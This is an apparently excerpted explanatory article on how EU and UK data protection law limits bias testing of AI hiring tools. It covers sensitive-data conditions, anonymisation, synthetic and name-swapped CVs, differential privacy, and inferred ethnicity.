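| (b) Technical limits on reuse, modern security, pseudonymisation | Store ethnicity under a code, where neither the screener nor the sales team can reach it |
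| (c) Strict controls on access, with documentation | Authorise two or three analysts, bind them to confidentiality and log what they open |
| (d) No access by other parties | Give employers group totals but never an applicant's ethnicity |
| (e) Deletion once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set an end date before the test and delete the ethnicity data by then |
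| (f) Written reasons | Record why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do |

The vendor must also decide how many people to ask for their ethnicity. Stratified sampling can reduce the number of applicants in the test but increase the number who must be asked. For a tool that advances 20% of the majority and 15% of the minority, it cuts the test from about 4,950 applicants to about 1,800, of whom 850 are from the minority. If the majority is ten times as large as the minority, the vendor would have to ask about 9,350 people to find those 850, even if everyone answered. Without stratification, it would have to ask only about 4,950.

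At the other extreme, a test can be too small to justify. An authority might reasonably ask how collecting 400 people's ethnicity can be strictly necessary when only 20 of them belong to the minority, too few to show much about bias. The insurer's best answer would be that other employers are running the same test and the vendor will combine their totals.

Condition (d) makes it hard to combine the records themselves, because sensitive data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". If 50 employers each collected ethnicity data under Article 4a, they could not send the individual answers to the vendor for one large test. The vendor could avoid the transfer by collecting the answers directly from applicants. This might also reassure applicants, because the employer would never see their answers.

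Article 4a doesn't define "other parties", so it is unclear whether the phrase includes a company that merely stores the data on the controller's behalf. The GDPR does not treat such a company, which it calls a processor, as a "third party", but the two phrases may not mean the same thing. On the strictest reading, an employer couldn't keep the answers in a recruitment system that its vendor hosts. Van Bekkum thinks that condition (d) rules out platforms for sharing sensitive data, but that a provider may still receive anonymised data from an organisation that lawfully collected the data, such as a statistics office.

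Many hiring tools also depend on another company's AI. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a paper by researchers and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examines a recruitment system that uses an outside supplier's language model to read and score CVs. The vendor of such a system can send the supplier only the CVs and match the scores to the ethnicity data on its own computers.

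A vendor that meets all six conditions still needs a legal ground under Article 6, because Article 4a applies in addition to the GDPR. Van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible ground for a provider, but until the duty to look for bias applies, the vendor would have to rely on legitimate interests. Applicants could then object under Article 21, and if many do, the sample may become unrepresentative. Once legal obligation becomes the ground, that right will no longer apply to the test. The insurer can't switch to legal obligation, because Article 4a(2) imposes no obligation on it.

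### One test or continuous monitoring

Condition (e) suits a one-time test. The vendor finds a bias, corrects it, checks that the correction worked and deletes the ethnicity data. If it finds no bias, it must delete the data when the retention period ends, which under the storage limitation principle would be when it has finished the analysis.

A vendor that updates its screener every three months, however, would need newly labelled applicants for each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference each time, it would need about 450 minority applicants a quarter, or 1,800 a year. Many vendors could not find that many and would have to test less often or accept less certain results.

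The omission of monitoring was probably deliberate. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have allowed providers to use sensitive data for "bias monitoring, detection and correction". The final Act left out monitoring, which van Bekkum interprets as a choice to stop providers from processing sensitive data throughout a system's life. Article 4a doesn't restore monitoring to the text.

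A vendor could still run a series of separate tests. It could collect ethnicity data from this spring's applicants, complete the test, delete the data and do the same next spring with different people. It could keep the group totals from each round and compare them over the years. It would need to show each time that the test was strictly necessary, which is easier after a major update than on a fixed schedule.

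An employer may have more freedom than its vendor to test for bias with sensitive data. Article 4a(1) limits providers to the checks in Article 10(2), which concern the data used to develop a system. Article 4a(2) doesn't mention those datasets and refers to possible biases in general, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That describes a hiring tool that learns from its own past recommendations, a problem that appears only once the tool is in use. The insurer could therefore argue that it may check live results. The deletion rule would still apply, and the insurer would have data on far fewer applicants than the vendor.

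Article 72 of the AI Act will also require vendors of hiring tools to monitor them after sale. A vendor may then have a duty to watch for problems but no clear permission to keep using ethnicity data for that purpose. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and that guidance would be an obvious place to address this.

British law is more accommodating, since paragraph 8 expressly covers keeping equality "under review".

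| | Sex or age, EU | Ethnicity, EU (Article 4a) | Ethnicity, UK (paragraph 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Necessary | Strictly necessary | Necessary |
| Must the controller rule out synthetic and anonymised data? | Only as part of the necessity test | Yes, and record why | Only as part of the necessity test |
| Sharing individual records | Possible with a legal ground | Prohibited | Possible with a legal ground |
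| Deletion | When the purpose no longer requires the data | Once the bias is corrected, or earlier if the retention period ends | When the purpose no longer requires the data |
| Continuous monitoring | Possible if justified | Doubtful for vendors, arguable for employers | Expressly covered |

A vendor in the EU could therefore check its tool's treatment of women every month but its treatment of ethnic minorities only occasionally. Readers of the vendor's reports might wrongly take the lack of recent figures on ethnicity to mean there was no problem.

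### Sensitive data left in training sets by accident

The pending reform of the GDPR would add another exception to Article 9, for sensitive data that end up in an AI dataset even though the developer tried to keep them out. CVs often contain such data, such as a position in a union or a long illness. A vendor that trains on 100,000 CVs can't easily find every sentence that reveals them, and under the current rules processing each one may breach Article 9.

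The Commission's original text would require developers to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and to remove any that they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to prevent the data from influencing the system's output or reaching anyone else.

This exception would not help a vendor that wants to test for ethnic bias. It would cover sensitive data that end up in a dataset by accident, and it would require the vendor to remove them. A vendor testing for bias collects ethnicity data on purpose and needs to keep them until the test is finished, so it would still have to rely on Article 4a.

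Removing sensitive data could make a bias test less realistic. If the vendor deletes every mention of illness from its test CVs but the live tool receives unedited ones, the test can't show whether the tool marks people down for having been ill. To find that out, the vendor would have to keep some of those mentions and meet the conditions of Article 4a for health data.

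## Anonymised, pseudonymised and synthetic applicants

Article 4a lets the vendor use ethnicity data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be effective, so the vendor has to know what those substitutes can do. The vendor also has a practical reason to want them, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. It could keep a truly anonymous test set for years, share it with other companies and run every new version of its tool on it.

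### Why a CV without a name can still identify someone

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, the test for anonymity takes into account every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), a case about the IP addresses of visitors to German government websites, the Court of Justice added that a means doesn't count if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort.

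In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor proposed judging whether data is anonymous by asking whether someone can still single out one person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer something new about a person from the data.

A CV without a name can often still single out one person. A country might have 100,000 accountants, and a typical employer there might have employed 50 of them. If accountants chose employers at random, the expected number who had worked for any two particular employers would be 100,000 × (50 ÷ 100,000)² = 0.025. A CV that lists both employers would therefore probably fit nobody else. Real careers overlap more than this, because people tend to move between similar firms in the same city. But a CV also gives job titles, a university and the month each job began, which make it less likely to fit someone else.

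The best-known re-identification studies concern other kinds of records, such as phone locations, although one looked at workplaces. Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, used US census data on where people live and work. When they knew both places to the nearest census block, often a single city block, the median worker was the only person who matched. The median worker was one of 21 when they knew only the census tracts, which have a few thousand residents each, and one of almost 35,000 when they knew only the counties. A CV that gives a home address and a current employer reveals at least as much as the block-level data.

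Finding the person is also easy, because many people publish the same career history on LinkedIn. Under the ICO's guidance on anonymisation, the test is whether a "motivated intruder" could identify the person. The intruder is assumed to be reasonably competent, with internet access but no specialist skills. For many CVs, the intruder would only have to search for two employers and a job title. In its audits, the ICO told vendors to check that their anonymisation was effective.

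To anonymise the accountant's CV, the vendor would have to make it less specific. "Senior auditor, March 2019 to June 2022" at a named insurer might become "audit job at a large company, about three years". That could protect the accountant, but it would also hide a nine-month gap before the next job, so the vendor could no longer test whether its tool penalises career breaks.

California has a similar exemption for "deidentified" information, which a business can't reasonably link to a particular person. The business must also commit publicly to keeping the data in that form and contractually bind anyone who receives it.

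### *EDPS v SRB*: the same file in different hands

Pseudonymised data remain personal data for whoever holds the key to the codes. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on whether they are also personal data for someone without the key.

The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular Español collapsed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people.

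Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled that decision. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the General Court's ruling and sent the case back.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their data, because the duty to inform depends on what the controller knows when it collects the data, not on what Deloitte could later do with the file.

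The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS didn't have to examine the content, purpose or effects of each comment. The same reasoning would apply to an applicant's cover letter or written answers to interview questions.

The SRB is an EU body, so a separate regulation applied to it instead of the GDPR. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, which makes the ruling relevant to private companies. Like *SCHUFA*, the ruling doesn't bind British courts.

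### Sending coded applications to an outside auditor

Suppose the insurer asks an outside auditor to check its hiring tool for ethnic bias. The insurer replaces the 400 applicants' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the auditor the file. The records are still personal data for the insurer, so it needs a legal ground to send them and must mention this kind of recipient in its privacy notice.

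Whether the file is personal data for the auditor depends on what is in it. If the insurer sends whole CVs, the auditor could look up many of the careers online, so the CVs are probably personal data for the auditor too. If it sends only a code, an ethnic group and a result for each applicant, the auditor probably can't identify anyone.

To run next year's version of the tool on this year's applicants, the auditor needs to keep their CVs, which are the part of the file that identifies people. The short table is safer to keep, but the auditor can use it only to recalculate this year's impact ratio.

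The pending reform of the GDPR would put part of the *SRB* ruling into legislation. The Commission had wanted to go further and rewrite the definition of personal data. Under its text, quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a potential later recipient could. The data protection authorities objected, and White reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

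The member states kept the existing definition and proposed a new Article 25a on pseudonymisation. According to Cornelißen's summary, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the person. If that third party passed the data to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again. A company that handles data on a controller's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR.

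| What the auditor receives, and its role | After *SRB* | Under the proposed Article 25a |
|---|---|---|
| Coded CVs; it decides its own purposes | Probably personal data for the auditor | The same |
| Codes, ethnic groups and results; it decides its own purposes | Probably not personal data for the auditor | The same, unless it passes them to someone who can identify the applicants |
| Codes, ethnic groups and results; it follows the insurer's instructions | Open to argument | The GDPR applies to the auditor as a processor |

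The article would therefore impose fewer duties on an independent auditor than on one that the insurer controls. A June draft by the Council of the EU, with similar rules numbered 29a, would apply the GDPR to a transfer of data unless the sender could rule out that the recipient had, or could obtain, reasonable means of identifying people. An auditor publishing its table would find that hard to rule out for very small groups. The draft also left the controller responsible for demonstrating that its coding worked, and required the EDPB to give an opinion on suitable techniques.

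Article 4a forbids the insurer from giving other parties access to ethnicity data collected under it, and neither *SRB* nor Article 25a clearly solves this problem. The data are still personal for the insurer that sends them. A more cautious insurer could withhold the ethnicity data and match the auditor's scores to ethnic groups itself. The auditor would then have to trust the insurer's calculation, which makes the audit less independent.

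### When a trained model is personal data

According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on CVs is not necessarily anonymous, even if the vendor deletes every CV after training. To treat it as anonymous, the developer must show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data about those in the training set directly from the model, or to obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. This assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

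How much a model reveals about an applicant depends largely on its type. A simple CV scorer may consist of 50 numbers, one for each feature such as years of experience. If the vendor calculated them from 100,000 applications, they probably reveal nothing about the accountant. Other scorers compare each new CV with the most similar old ones, so they have to store the old records, which remain in the model even if the vendor deletes the training file.

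Language models can reproduce some of the personal data they were trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. A vendor that fine-tunes a language model on CVs should expect a regulator to ask whether the model could reproduce a candidate's career history in the same way.

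The EDPB expects documentation of how the developer selected and cleaned the data and trained the model, and of how well the model resisted attacks. In one type of attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person was in the training set, and members of small groups are especially vulnerable to this. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more permissive view in July 2024, arguing that a large language model doesn't store personal data, although its outputs may contain them.

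If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself. The EDPB accepted that this can be true even if the developer trained it unlawfully. The developer remains liable for the training, and anyone who uses the model to score a new applicant is still processing that applicant's data.

### How synthetic applicants are made

Synthetic applicants are artificial records that a tester can feed into a hiring tool in place of real ones. Testers make them in three main ways, all of which depend on real data at some point.

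| Method | Real data it needs | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV templates with swapped names | Some realistic CVs, and names that signal a group | Everything in the CV except the name | Differences between the groups' real careers |
| A generative model fitted to real CVs | Many real records, with group labels | Common patterns, such as which degrees lead to which jobs | Rare careers, and anything the original sample missed |
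| Text written by a language model | A job description, and the text on which the model was trained | Plausible careers and fluent writing | Real frequencies, odd layouts and ordinary mistakes |

Social scientists used templates long before AI. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan took CVs from job-search websites, altered them, assigned names at random and sent nearly 5,000 applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applications with typically white names received a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with typically Black names. Because this method starts with real people's CVs, a tester who used it in Europe would need a legal ground for using them.

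A generative model learns how characteristics occur together in real records and then generates new combinations. It might learn, for example, that most applicants with an auditing certificate have worked for an accounting firm. To reproduce differences between ethnic groups, the model must be trained on each real applicant's ethnicity, so the vendor has to satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR to create synthetic data, even though the data were meant to avoid that requirement.

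The model also can't add information about a small group. If the vendor fitted a model to the insurer's applications, it could generate 10,000 majority and 10,000 minority applicants. If the tool advanced 30% of the majority and 25% of the minority applicants, as it did with the real ones, the usual formula would give a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.87 for the impact ratio. That looks far more precise than the real interval of 0.38 to 1.81, but the minority results still come from the same 20 people, so the narrow interval describes the generator and gives almost no information about future applicants.

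Synthetic records are not automatically anonymous either. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, attacked several generators and found that synthetic data either left some people exposed or lost much of its usefulness. They also found it hard to predict who would be exposed. A generator fitted to 20 minority applicants could easily produce a near copy of one who had an unusual career.

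With a language model, a tester does not need a file of applicants and can generate 500 CVs of accountants with between two and twenty years' experience within minutes. However, the applicants' characteristics then depend on the model. If too few of the minority applicants it generates have a foreign qualification, the test will understate any bias against people who have one. The tester can specify the correct share, but must first learn it from real applicants.

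FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination in hiring software, asked people to donate their CVs and used them as a basis for synthetic ones. The synthetic CVs therefore draw on real careers, and the donors know what their data are for. However, the synthetic CVs can reflect only the kinds of people who were willing to donate.

One vendor in the UK audits ran a search tool over a large database of potential candidates. It had tested the tool's accuracy but left bias testing to an outside organisation, which used only artificial datasets made for the purpose. The vendor was also guessing real candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names and profiles, and recruiters could use the guesses to filter people in or out of the results. The ICO thought this was unlikely to be fair or lawful, and told the vendor to test for discrimination with accurate and adequate information.

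The ICO didn't explain what was wrong with the artificial datasets, so the case doesn't establish that testing with such data is worthless. But testing how the tool ranks invented profiles would not show which real candidates the recruiters were filtering out.

### What swapping names shows

Language models have made name-swapping tests easier to run, since a researcher can submit thousands of CVs without taking up employers' time. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) tested 22 language models on pairs of CVs for 70 professions. A language model had written the CVs, and each pair had one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a model that ignored gender would have chosen women half the time. The models chose women in 56.9% of 30,800 decisions. They also tended to prefer whichever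 candidate came first in the prompt.

For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) created about 361,000 CVs by randomly combining work experience, education, skills and names, and had five models score each one separately. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men received lower scores than white men. At a typical cut-off, the gaps would have changed the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

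The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added details to the prompts, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Models that had shown little bias with simpler prompts then produced interview rates that differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested in all three studies. A vendor therefore has to test its own product with the prompts it uses.

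Because only the name on the CV changes, a difference in the results must come from the name. This is strong evidence of a causal effect, which real applicant pools can rarely provide because applicants differ in many ways at once. But the test doesn't measure the impact ratio among actual applicants.

Suppose a hiring tool ignores names and advances 30% of applicants with a domestic degree and 10% of those with a foreign one. If 10% of majority applicants and 60% of minority applicants have foreign degrees, the tool advances 28% of the majority and 18% of the minority, an impact ratio of 0.64. Swapping the applicants' names would not change any of these results.

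The opposite can happen too. Another tool advances 50% of majority applicants who have a professional certificate and 20% of those who don't, but takes five percentage points off both rates for anyone with a minority name. If a third of majority applicants and half of minority applicants hold the certificate, the tool advances 30% of each group. The impact ratio is 1, even though every minority applicant has a lower chance because of their name.

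EU equality law distinguishes between these two cases. Treating someone worse because of their ethnicity is direct discrimination, and a name-swapping test can help to prove it. A neutral criterion that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. Testers can find indirect discrimination only if they know what the real applicants are like.

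Names are also an imperfect signal of ethnicity, because they can suggest social class or age too, and some minorities have names that a tool can't distinguish from the majority's. Many vendors remove names before scoring, so swapping them can't reveal anything. A tester could swap other details instead, such as a university or membership of a religious charity, but would then have to decide whether the tool had a legitimate reason to treat the two CVs differently.

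### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to the results of a test, rather than changing the applicants' records, so that the published figure reveals very little about any one person. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) introduced the method in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

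Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 1, changing one applicant's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 times, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether the tool advanced the accountant.

The usual method for protecting a count adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. One person can change the number of applicants advanced by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation is then √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1.

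If an employer's tool advances 800 of 4,000 majority applicants and 15 of 100 minority applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75. For simplicity, this example assumes that the employer publishes the exact numbers of applicants and adds noise only to the numbers advanced.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical noise in each count | 1.4 people | 14 people |
| Typical effect on the majority's selection rate | 0.04 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
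| Typical effect on the minority's selection rate | 1.4 percentage points | 14 percentage points |
| Typical change in the impact ratio from the minority's noise | 0.07 | 0.7 |

At ε = 0.1, the published ratio could easily be close to zero or well above 1. At ε = 1, the loss of accuracy is modest, because the number of minority applicants who advance already varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, and the noise raises this to 3.8. In both cases, nearly all the lost accuracy is in the figure for the smaller group.

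Each further release of figures about the same people weakens the protection. If the employer publishes four such results at ε = 1, the combined guarantee can weaken to ε = 4. At that level, one person's record could make a set of results 55 times as likely. Neither the GDPR nor the EDPB's opinion specifies how low ε must be for data to be anonymous.

A vendor can also apply differential privacy to training, by limiting how far each record can change the model and adding noise at every step. The EDPB lists this among the measures that support a claim of anonymity. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that models trained this way lost more accuracy for underrepresented groups than for others. For synthetic data, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) found in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* that differential privacy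 made small groups too large in some datasets and even smaller in others, and that models trained on either kind lost the most accuracy for those groups.

The method is most useful when many employers combine their totals, since a single employer's figures can reveal what happened to one applicant. If 50 insurers each had 20 minority applicants and advanced 5 of them, they would have advanced 250 in total. If each insurer added separate noise to its counts at ε = 1, the error in that total would have a standard deviation of 10, and the interval around the impact ratio would widen only from 0.75–0.93 to about 0.73–0.95. At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation would be 100, too large for a useful test. A trusted body could reduce that to 14 by adding noise once to the combined total, but the insurers would have to give it their exact figures.

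## Surveys, inferred characteristics and donated applications

Random noise can protect an impact ratio once someone has calculated it, but calculating it requires knowing each applicant's group. The insurer can ask applicants for their group or estimate it from their names and addresses. It can also test the tool on CVs that other people have donated.

### Asking applicants

A voluntary survey usually gives the best labels, because people describe themselves. It can also cover religion and sexual orientation, which a CV rarely reveals. The ICO suggests sending the survey after the recruitment process. For its audits, one vendor of game-based assessments sent candidates an optional survey after they finished the games and added the answers to anonymous profiles. It used those profiles to make its training and test sets representative, then ran another check on the profiles of candidates who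 hadn't answered.

Many people don't answer demographic surveys. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey. That survey isn't part of a job application, so an employer might get a higher response rate.

There is less evidence about who declines, and those who do may not always be minorities. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) describes a European campaign that asked people to donate their CVs and answer questions about themselves. Ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQ+ people made up a larger share of the donors than of the population.

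If applicants decline the survey at random, the employer's estimate of the selection-rate ratio is less precise but not biased. The estimate is biased when the decision to answer depends on both the applicant's group and the result. Suppose a tool advances 800 of 4,000 majority applicants (20%) and 60 of 400 minority applicants (15%), a true ratio of 0.75, and the employer sends its survey after announcing the results. The response rate is 80% among minority applicants who advanced and 60% among everyone else. The employer then counts 48 successes among 252 minority respondents, a rate of 19%, and calculates a ratio of 0.95.

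If 80% of the applicants the tool advanced and 60% of those it rejected had answered in both groups, the ratio would have been 0.76, close to the true figure. The employer can't easily tell which case applies. It knows everyone's result, so it can compare the people who answered with those who didn't, but in the first case the tool advanced 19.9% of respondents and 19.0% of non-respondents. The minority is too small a part of either total for the distortion to show.

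Asking before anyone knows the result would remove the most direct cause of the problem. Some of the problem could remain, because an applicant with a long gap for illness may be both more likely to fail and less willing to disclose a disability. LinkedIn tried to correct its survey statistically by estimating how likely different kinds of members were to respond. The corrected figures showed the correct direction of bias but not its correct size, and each AI system would have needed a new correction.

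### What New York's audits lacked

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the law, states that "imputed or inferred data cannot be used" in the audit.

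The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, points out that employers therefore depend on what candidates choose to report. Employers must publish the number of people whose group they don't know. They can leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If they have too few real records, they can use test data, for which the city sets no standard. The law requires no action after a bad result.

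*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines 116 audits that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours to find. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was recorded for. Even so, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing applicants by sex alone.

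To show how much the missing answers could matter, the researchers calculated limits for each group's selection rate. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool advanced s, and x applicants didn't state their group, then:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Both limits assume that all x people belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it advanced them all. Suppose an employer knows the ethnicity of 4,000 majority and 400 minority applicants, and the tool advanced them at the usual rates of 20% and 15%, but 100 more people didn't answer. The minority's rate could be anywhere from 12% to 32%, and the impact ratio from 0.6 to 1.6, although only about 2% of the answers are missing.

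Across the New York audits, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. In the example, that assumption narrows the range to between 0.73 and 0.84, so the result could still be a pass or a fail.

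Some audits used test data in which applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, which gives every group similar scores however the real tool behaves. One auditor passed tools without knowing the race or sex of the vast majority of people the tools had assessed.

The state comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city committed to adopting most of the recommendations. Better enforcement could produce more audits but wouldn't make more applicants answer the survey.

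### Estimating ethnicity from a surname and an address

The standard American method of filling such gaps has the name Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses two census tables. One gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each ethnic group, and the other gives the share of each group that lives in each area. The method combines them as follows:

P(group given surname and place) ∝ P(group given surname) × P(place given group)

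Strictly, the last term should be the probability of the place given both the group and the surname. BISG drops the surname because it assumes that, within a group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. It then divides each group's result by the sum for all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to the minority and 60% to the majority, and that 0.3% of the minority and 0.1% of the majority live in the applicant's postcode. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for the minority and 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for the majority. The probability that the applicant belongs to the minority is therefore 0.0012 ÷ (0.0012 + 0.0006), or 67%.

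Where a person lives can affect an estimate of their ethnicity more than their surname does. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) includes an invented example in which someone called Johnson with a Puerto Rican postcode has an 89% probability of being Hispanic.

BISG's independence assumption is often false. Among Asian Americans, people named Kim are more likely than others to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. BISG is also less accurate for younger people, and its six categories are broad. It needs national tables that link surnames and areas to ethnicity. A German insurer couldn't simply copy it, because Germany's census doesn't ask about ethnicity.

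### How wrong labels hide a real difference

Suppose a vendor uses such estimates to label every applicant as minority or majority. The tool's true selection rates are 20% for the majority and 15% for the minority, a ratio of 0.75. Of the applicants labelled minority, 30% really belong to the majority, and of those labelled majority, 5% really belong to the minority. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who advances, the vendor will measure these rates:

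- labelled minority: 0.70 × 15% + 0.30 × 20% = 16.5%
- labelled majority: 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 15% = 19.75%

The measured ratio is 16.5 ÷ 19.75 = 0.84, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. Testing more applicants doesn't help, because the confidence interval narrows around 0.84 instead of the true ratio of 0.75.

A vendor that knows its error rates can correct for the wrong labels, which shrink the measured gap between the groups to 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.65 of its true size. Dividing the measured gap of 3.25 percentage points by 0.65 gives the true gap of 5 points, from which the vendor can calculate each group's rate. The correction also magnifies random error, so the vendor needs about 2.4 times as many applicants to measure the gap equally precisely. It still needs a survey, because it has to learn the error rates from people who have stated their ethnicity.

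The correction fails if the mistakes are related to selection. Suppose the tool marks people down for unfamiliar surnames. Minority applicants with common majority surnames would do better than other minority applicants, but the vendor would wrongly count them as majority applicants. The measured ratio could then overstate the minority's disadvantage.

Some researchers avoid labels and use the probabilities themselves as weights. If pᵢ is the probability that applicant i belongs to a group, and vᵢ is 1 if the tool advanced that applicant and 0 if it didn't, the group's selection rate is:

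Σ pᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ

The applicant with a 67% probability counts as two-thirds of a minority applicant and one-third of a majority applicant. Nobody receives a single label, but the result can still be wrong. If there are 4,000 majority and 400 minority applicants, and each has an estimated minority probability of 70% or 5%, in line with the error rates above, the weighted ratio is 0.92. That is further from the true ratio than the 0.84 from labels. More than half of the minority group's weight comes from people with a 5% probability, nearly all of whom belong to the majority.

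Weighting gives the right answer if the tool treats people with the same surname and address alike, whatever their group. Osoba and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels caused more error than probabilities, so neither method is always better. They also acknowledge that errors in the estimates can affect the final comparison.

### Whether inferred data can be good enough

The ICO treats inferred ethnicity as special category data. It also states that inferred or estimated data "will not be adequate and accurate enough" to monitor bias, and so will not comply with the law. The vendors it audited could estimate only gender, ethnicity and age, and only in broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". They generally couldn't show that their estimates were reliable, and very few had properly assessed the risk that their tests would miss a bias.

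The researchers' best reply is that a bias test needs accurate group averages, which are possible even when many individual guesses are wrong. This is statistically sound if the tester knows what errors the guesses contain, but the audited vendors apparently didn't. The ICO's wording covers estimates in general, so even a British vendor that had measured and corrected its errors would have to persuade the regulator to make an exception. It would also have to meet a condition under Article 9, because a 67% probability that someone belongs to an ethnic minority is information about that person's ethnicity.

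LinkedIn checked its estimates against the answers to its survey. Adding first names did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Leaving out the address made them slightly better on average but worse for smaller groups. These comparisons cover only the 6% of members who answered, so they can't show how accurate the estimates are for everyone else.

### Encrypted tests and outside partners

LinkedIn's system, which now runs in production, divides the information between two teams. A testing team holds the ethnicity estimates, and the product team that runs an AI system holds its scores and outcomes. They calculate the result together in four main steps:

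1. The testing team estimates each member's probabilities and combines them with the survey answers, after randomly changing about 5% of those answers. It also lowers very high probabilities slightly, so that survey answers don't stand out.
2. Each team encrypts its member IDs, and the other team encrypts them again. The order of the two keys makes no difference, so the same member ends up with the same code in both files. The testing team matches the codes and then deletes them.
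3. The product team encrypts its results in a way that lets the testing team weight them and add them up without reading them. This technique is homomorphic encryption.
4. The testing team multiplies the encrypted totals for each group by a random number and returns them. The product team decrypts them and divides one by the other, which cancels the random number and leaves the group's average.

| | Testing team | Product team |
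|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity probabilities | Can read them, at first with member IDs and later without | Receives them only in encrypted form |
| Each member's results | Receives them only in encrypted form | Can read them |
| Group averages | Handles them only in encrypted form, unless the teams arrange otherwise | Can read them |

Both teams delete the individual data and the keys afterwards. Members can opt out of having their data used, according to Badrinarayanan and colleagues.

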